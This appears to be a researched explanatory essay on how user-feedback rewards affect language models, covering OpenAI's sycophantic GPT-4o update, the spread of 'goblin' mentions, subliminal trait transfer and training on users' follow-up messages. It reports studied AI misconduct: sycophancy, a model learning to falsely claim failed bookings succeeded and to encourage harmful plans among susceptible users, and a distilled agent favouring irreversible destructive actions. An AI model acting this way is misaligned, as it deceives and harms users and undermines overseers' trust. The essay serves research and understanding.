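OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment". To confirm it, the company would have had to train the update without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes, and compare the results. Neither account includes such a test, the weights of the rewards, or how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. Meta, by contrast, had measured how much its heart reward reduced helpfulness and safety. OpenAI also said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

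Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from teams at OpenAI, who concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its first post, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". This explanation is still a judgment, and no published experiment supports it.

Evidence also suggests that the thumbs reward was not the only cause. Staff called the failed version HH and the version they restored GG. GG dated from late March and was itself too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Some of the troubling conversations that users reported to OpenAI began in March, before HH existed. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three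 of whom died. HH was the default for less than a week, so the rollback could not have ended the wider problem.

Researchers can look for earlier causes in open models, because the developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

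*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained model tested. Because much fine-tuning data is synthetic, a model could learn sycophancy from another model's outputs before any user has rated its responses.

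These studies are a good reason not to blame all sycophancy on ratings, but they do not rule out the thumbs reward as a contributor. Yang and colleagues studied preference training in small open models, and none of the three studies used a reward based on feedback from live ChatGPT users. A model can be sycophantic after fine-tuning and become much more so when a developer rewards approval directly.

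### Why the checks failed

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company did not require a test for sycophancy before release, although its written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

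The A/B test also looked positive. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used ChatGPT. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily.

This was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had also trained the model on users' approval. If a thumbs-up depends on both how much an answer helps and how good it makes the user feel, training on thumbs-up ratings can raise their number by improving either one. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings can show that the number rose, but not which of the two improved. A larger test would measure the same total more precisely but still wouldn't separate help from flattery.

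Although return visits and side-by-side choices differ slightly from the training reward, flattery can raise them too, as Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts suggests. An independent check would need a measure that flattery does not improve. In the café example, a developer could ask people who know the restaurant trade to judge the advice, or ask users months later whether they regretted following it.

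The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the *Times*, however, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

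OpenAI chose favourable numbers over the subjective impression of a few employees, which it later called "the wrong call". Those employees were the only part of the review that could notice flattery and did not depend on users' approval, though it is often sensible to prefer user data to the taste of a few employees.

### An experiment with susceptible users

Even a sycophancy test may miss a model that treats some users differently. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported a controlled experiment on this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation: therapy-like chats, requests to book something, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for these, covering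 28 narrower situations such as gambling or booking a flight.

A language model played the user in place of human participants and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model that wrote the responses with KTO, a method that resembles DPO but uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The new model held more conversations, and the researchers repeated the process.

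When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but the user could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage gambling, drug use and theft.

The more revealing test mixed two kinds of users in the therapy-like chats. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority rewarded the model for supporting harmful plans. Notes in the prompt, presented as the AI's memory, described the users in this minority as gullible or dependent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

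Williams and colleagues then varied the clues to the user's type, with equal numbers of each type. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to use the colour to tell the types apart. When there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, it had to infer the user's type during the conversation and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

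Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. For the model trained with 2% susceptible users, the scores were the same as before training. A test that averages over many ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that depends on a few personal details. Similarly, although OpenAI said it had no evidence of a broad effect of memory, a narrow effect might still be severe for some people. But OpenAI has not reported that GPT-4o targeted anyone in this way.

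Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples improved the models' scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about its success and began to talk users out of booking.

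The experiment shows that such behaviour can arise but does not measure how often it would. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and they concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The basic runs also trained almost entirely on approval, whereas OpenAI combined it with rewards for accuracy and safety. The result was not limited to one small model, however, since larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. The number of susceptible users is unknown. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while mental health professionals told the *Times* that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

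### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These are sensible responses to this failure, but they would help less with a fault that nobody has thought to test for, such as the tendency to mention goblins that a different reward later produced.

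OpenAI also changed its training to reduce sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

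That is a large improvement, but the result shares a weakness with the failed A/B test. If the scorer used in training also graded the results, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that scorer penalizes, and OpenAI does not say in the system card whether the two scorers were different. The figures from live traffic are more convincing than those from the fixed prompts, though they still depend on how OpenAI defines sycophancy. OpenAI also kept using feedback from users. It trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers each request, partly on users' preferences and on when they switch models.

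In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI says that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI let them choose a friendlier personality. Also in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

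### Sycophancy in 2026

Short tests can make sycophancy look like a solved problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic with brief probes, such as a false premise or an objection to a correct answer. Nearly all the sycophancy rates were zero, though the samples were small.

Longer conversations give a very different result. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who defends a false factual belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns and never gives in. They used 100 examples of each. The table shows how often each model endorsed the user's claim within 5 turns and within 25.

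| Model | False belief | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% → 65% | 0% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% → 74% | 9% → 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% → 92% | 30% → 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 97% | 41% → 62% |

The false-belief figures include a few cases, at most 8% for these models, in which the model lacked the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result, but a person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88% of them. Few real users would argue for 25 turns about how traffic lights detect cars, so these rates do not describe everyday use, but they show that a model can pass a five-turn test and still give in later. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often contained the correct answer even when the reply abandoned it.

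The evidence on whether models are becoming less sycophantic is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 opening messages about economic and social decisions to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* describes Stanford research that found sycophancy growing while many other known weaknesses faded. Neither result contradicts OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, since a company can remove the most blatant flattery from one model while a milder tendency to side with the user remains.

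Reducing sycophancy can also make a model unpleasant. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored eight widely used models separately on sticking to the facts and on acknowledging the user's feelings. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, but they became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. Some older tests count any sympathy as sycophancy, so training a model to do well on them could produce the same coldness.

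Users do not always reward more flattery, either. Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot favoured people's initial leanings, but it still moved those who leaned in opposite directions closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information. Personal conflicts may be different, since Cheng and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot higher when it took their side. The same thumbs reward could therefore discourage flattery in conversations about investments and encourage it in conversations about quarrels with friends.

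## How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful writing style. The habit is an unusually well-documented case of a quirk passing from one model generation to the next, probably in part through training data the models wrote themselves.

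### How OpenAI found the cause

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked it to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

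Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4. Creature words were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, which gave a clue to the cause. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

The system prompt for the Nerdy personality included instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, which explains part of the difference. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the training itself, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses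 with either word.

This comparison rules out differences between users and between tasks as explanations for the higher reward, but it doesn't prove that the word itself raised it. The responses that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout. OpenAI could have checked by replacing each mention with something plainer and scoring the response again, but it reports no such test. The effect on the model would be much the same either way, because training makes the whole response more likely, including any mention of goblins.

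### Two ways for the habit to spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in responses written without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions per 10,000 responses had doubled from 100 to 200 with the prompt, they would have roughly doubled from 1 to 2 without it.

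Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern by itself. The same parameters generate Nerdy and ordinary responses, so an update that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under all prompts. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training in this way.

Reusing a model's rollouts for supervised fine-tuning can spread the habit further. The next model learns to imitate any mentions of goblins in the rollouts and then produces more, some of which may end up in later training data. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

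OpenAI did not measure how much the reward and the fine-tuning examples each contributed. It doesn't report what share of the fine-tuning examples contained creature words, or how many of those came from Nerdy rollouts. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been in use. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to train one version of GPT-5.5 without the reward and another without the creature examples.

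### What users contributed

OpenAI designed the faulty reward to encourage a style and does not describe it as based on user feedback. By contrast, user ratings played a part in the failed GPT-4o update.

Users helped expose the problem. Their complaints about overfamiliarity prompted the first investigation, and some noticed the increase in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also compared live traffic by the personality users had chosen, which led it to the Nerdy reward.

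Thumbs ratings would probably have been less useful than complaints. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a user might approve of every answer that contained one and still be tired of them after a month. A complaint can describe a pattern across many conversations. But these complaints were vague, and OpenAI needed several months, a colleague's hunch about two words and a second wave of goblins to find the cause.

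### The repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI published on GitHub.

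An instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets people run Codex without the instruction. The habit still matters because GPT-5.5 generated some of the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's EU training summary. A word filter can keep mentions of goblins out of such data, but OpenAI's account has no figures for any model trained after the repair.

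### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out a word may not remove the tendency behind it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discards any output that is not a properly formatted list of numbers. A "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences without seeing the prompt. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the prompt. The researchers found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was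 a tendency to give harmful answers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The owl prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, whatever the teacher is writing, and this slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also makes it favour owls. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect on the student almost disappeared. A different model represents owls differently, so the same numbers may not make it favour owls.

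*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. In one of its new tests, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for the student of a teacher that favored Trump. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

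Inspecting the numbers would have revealed little. Given a pair of sequences, one from a panda-loving teacher and one ordinary, a simple classifier trained to tell them apart would pick out the panda-loving teacher's only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### Does the student need the same base model?

In the original experiments, traits mostly failed to pass between different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts with the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher.

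Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. They trained many student models on numbers generated by teacher models that favored a particular animal, then counted the students that favored that animal more strongly than every control student did. By chance, this group would rarely include more than about 4% of students. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal among only the students in this group.

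| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student models' language ability, so these results may overstate the risk in practice.

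Sharing a base model mattered less with on-policy distillation, an increasingly common method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The teacher's probabilities contain far more information than a list of numbers, including how likely the teacher was to write "bear" at each point.

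Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method used in most experiments, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the prompts matched but only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training every parameter, but their model had only 160 million parameters, while the models Nief and colleagues tested had billions. It is therefore uncertain how much the effect matters in the full-scale training of a leading model.

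### Ten generations of owls

A trait that passes from one model to another is less worrying if it dies out in later generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

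When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls either, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction they had measured in owl-loving teachers. Adding the tenth generation's shift to an untrained copy of the model made the copy mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. Testing a model under a single prompt can therefore miss a trait it still has.

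The rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers selected because their teachers produced many usable numbers. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly text, the filter removed nearly all of it, and the trait did not transfer.

Mentions of goblins became more common from one OpenAI model to the next. In contrast, Vo and colleagues cite other work in which traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated fine-tuning, even when the training text openly displayed them. Copying alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase. A reward that kept favouring goblins is a more plausible explanation, but OpenAI's training differs too much from these experiments to be sure.

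### Biases less visible than an odd word

The goblins were easy to trace because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. A reward that slightly favoured emails threatening landlords with legal action would be harder to trace. Many good emails mention small claims court, so a word filter could not remove the bias without also removing useful examples. A developer would have to think of checking for such threats, then compare how often successive models made them.

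*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that model collapse always makes a model worse, while subliminal learning doesn't necessarily do so. Benchmarks may therefore not detect subliminal learning.

A model can inherit biases that affect its actions as well as its words. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every plan that contained any of 25 kinds of destructive word or named a destructive tool. A student model trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

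The result varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%, and some of the increase was a general effect of this kind of training. That general effect vanished when agents could investigate before acting, but the inherited bias remained. In that test, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Auditing the training examples with a language model did not prevent the transfer. However, the plans concerned files and accounts, so they were much more closely related to the trait than random numbers are to owls.

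Even a developer who knows the teacher's bias may test the student for the wrong one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured 30 related preferences at a time and found that in 75.3% of 900 cases, another preference grew more in the student than the teacher's own did. For instance, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Each student shared a base model with its teacher.

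Researchers are also developing ways to block the transfer during training. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) penalised a student model for moving too far in the direction associated with a trait. This reduced harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task, but the developer has to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Its tests cover only Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, and it assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. The goblin habit was largely tied to one prompt, so it might not meet that condition.

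## Turning users' follow-up messages into training data

A follow-up message often explains what was wrong with an answer, unlike a heart or a thumbs-up. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

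The complaint doesn't contain a better answer, so it is not yet a training example. A developer can have a model rewrite the answer as "YES" and train on the two versions as a preference pair. The developer can instead measure how the complaint changes the probability of each word in the original answer.

### How often users give feedback in conversation

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University looked for such messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages.

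| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Renewed attempt at the same request, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback, perhaps because people who get what they want leave early.

The category is broad, however. In one published example, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay and then objects, "i said 2000 + word". In another, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a particular world, then asks how its social classes see the practice. The second user's follow-up is a natural next question, and the first answer may have been good.

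### Rewriting answers in the light of feedback

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B. When a user asked for another attempt and gave feedback, they gave the model its earlier answer and the user's message and told it to revise the answer. They told it not to mention the feedback, because the revision has to work as a reply to the original request. A reply such as "Sorry, here is a shorter version" would make no sense before the user has complained. The model also had to follow safety guidelines even if the user wanted otherwise.

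An existing reward model then scored both versions, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that scored lower than the original. They also discarded pairs in which the original was short or very poor, or the rewrite scored far higher, since such pairs often come from unclear requests. This filter would remove the water example, because the original answer is only four words long.

The researchers then trained Llama on the pairs with DPO. The prompt left out the complaint but included a persona, a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered. A model had inferred the persona from that user's earlier messages. The persona lets Llama learn to write short answers for people who want them without shortening everyone's.

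Jin and colleagues kept the users' real messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones written by Llama, to avoid training Llama on OpenAI's text. As a result, a user may appear to complain that an essay is too short when Llama's version was long enough. The reward model may have removed some of these mismatches, but they don't report how many there were.

### Ranking answers by persona

Many requests have no follow-up. Llama wrote 64 answers to each of these, and the reward model scored them with the user's persona in its prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. These preference labels were synthetic because a model judged the answers, although the request and the history behind the persona came from the user.

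The personas also suggest that the tone that earns the most heart reactions may not be the one most people want. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% appeared to prefer serious, formal answers and only 4.9% casual or humorous ones, while Meta's heart reward had made its chatbot more cheerful. However, the two groups used different chatbots, and a model may infer a preference for formality from users who simply write dry requests.

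### How much the users contributed

Jin and colleagues also trained versions without the feedback to measure its value. The first results column in the next table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, judging on behalf of 100 held-out users, preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard tests in which an LLM judge compares answers with a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

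| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Ranking without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Ranking with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

The 77.9% on AlpacaEval is high for a model of this size, but ranking without any information about the user scored 77.0%. Before the adjustment for length, the gap was ten points (83.4% against 73.3%), so the personas probably made the answers longer. Feedback added only half a point to the rewrites' score on the same test. Most of the improvement on general benchmarks therefore came from the reward model and the extra training.

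The users' contribution is clearer in the first column, where feedback added 5.7 points to rewriting and personas added 3.4 to ranking. This test somewhat favours the trained models, because the judge used a persona generated with the same prompt as the training personas. Ten people also compared answers, and preferred the two models trained with user data to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues report no human comparison with the versions trained without user data.

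Filtering mattered far more than feedback. Rewriting raised the score on the user test by 23.4 points with the quality filter and by 2.5 points without it. Variety among users also helped. Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on about as much data from ten.

The study's reasoning result used simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems from a dataset in which annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first wrong step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and Llama rewrote the solution. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the comments were based on the annotators' labels, and people who ask for help with a maths problem often cannot find the faulty step themselves. The study also did not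 compare these rewrites with ones made without a hint, so nobody can tell how much the feedback helped.

Liu and colleagues had been more sceptical a few months earlier. They found that having a strong model use the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer was not necessarily better than having the strong model answer from scratch. Training on feedback improved results on MT-Bench, a test of short conversations, but not on a harder benchmark. A user's complaint can help a model correct an answer, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, but training on thousands of such corrections can still add little.

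### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

Kleine Buening and colleagues use neither a rewrite nor a reward model. They show the model the original request together with the user's reply, which the prompt describes as a future message that should guide the answer. The model does not write anything new. It only recalculates the probability of each token in the answer that the user has already received. The training signal for token *i* is

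$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation up to the request, *o* is the user's reply, *y*ᵢ is the token and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. If the reply makes a token more likely, *A*ᵢ is positive and training makes the model more inclined to write it. If the reply makes the token less likely, *A*ᵢ is negative and training discourages it.

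The next table applies the formula to the water example with invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.11 |

The method puts nearly all of the penalty on the comma, because the answer should have ended there. After the comma, "water" is a reasonable next word even for a model with the complaint in its context. A preference pair would record only that the whole answer was worse than another. The method is called self-distillation because the model with the complaint is the teacher for the same model without it.

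Unrelated replies should have little effect. When a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero throughout the email. When the user instead asked for a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative signals.

The paper also offers a proof that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model treats the user's reply as evidence about the answer, in line with Bayes' rule. This fits complaints badly, because users are most likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after an answer that ignored that instruction. A model that strictly followed Bayes' rule would make long answers more likely, since the complaint is evidence that the answer was probably too long. The method works only because models tend to follow the prompt and treat the complaint as guidance.

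Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, containing around 50,000 user replies, that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also tried the same number of randomly chosen conversations. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as word limits. The Arena-Hard prompts here are mostly maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro is a general exam.

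| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (DPO), selected conversations | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

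Most of the gains are small enough that a second run might not reproduce them, but they did not come from copying ChatGPT. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's logged answers halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. The same model played both the user and the judge, so the figure is probably too high. Fast adaptation is risky because, as the researchers acknowledge, the method cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Sycophancy could make this worse. If a user insists that a correct answer is false, a model that tends to give in will assign that answer a lower probability and then learn to avoid it.

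### Separating corrections from preferences

Another team's tests did not reproduce the gains from self-distillation. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 15,000 examples from WildFB, a different selection of WildChat feedback. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5 to 41.8 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 79.8, and a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral also got worse. Li and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, and they trained only a small LoRA add-on. Even so, their results suggest that the original gains may not carry over to new data.

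Their explanation is that one message often contains several kinds of feedback. Suppose the tenant who wanted an email of under 100 words replies, "That's 140 words. Mention that I've just had a baby. And will it rain tomorrow?" Li and colleagues call the complaint about length a Fix, because the word limit was part of the request and every good answer must respect it. The baby is a Spec, a detail that suits this email but that another good email could omit. The question about rain is a Null, from which the model should learn nothing about emails. Training on the whole message might teach the model to mention a baby in other tenants' emails to landlords.

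In SLIFT, the model splits each follow-up message into parts and labels each part a Fix, a Spec or a Null by comparing it with the original request. A user asking for something later does not count as evidence that the original request required it. Self-distillation on the Fixes then changes the model's default behaviour. The Specs train a second add-on, which reads each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a small change. For Qwen3-8B, 19.4% of the parts in WildFB were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Nulls.

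SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score from 44.5 to 47.7 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4, with almost no change on MMLU-Pro. In tests on the Mistral model, treating Specs like Fixes lowered the IFEval score from 69.7 to 67.6. Removing the examples that taught the second add-on to leave good answers alone lowered it to 57.6, well below the untrained model's 65.9.

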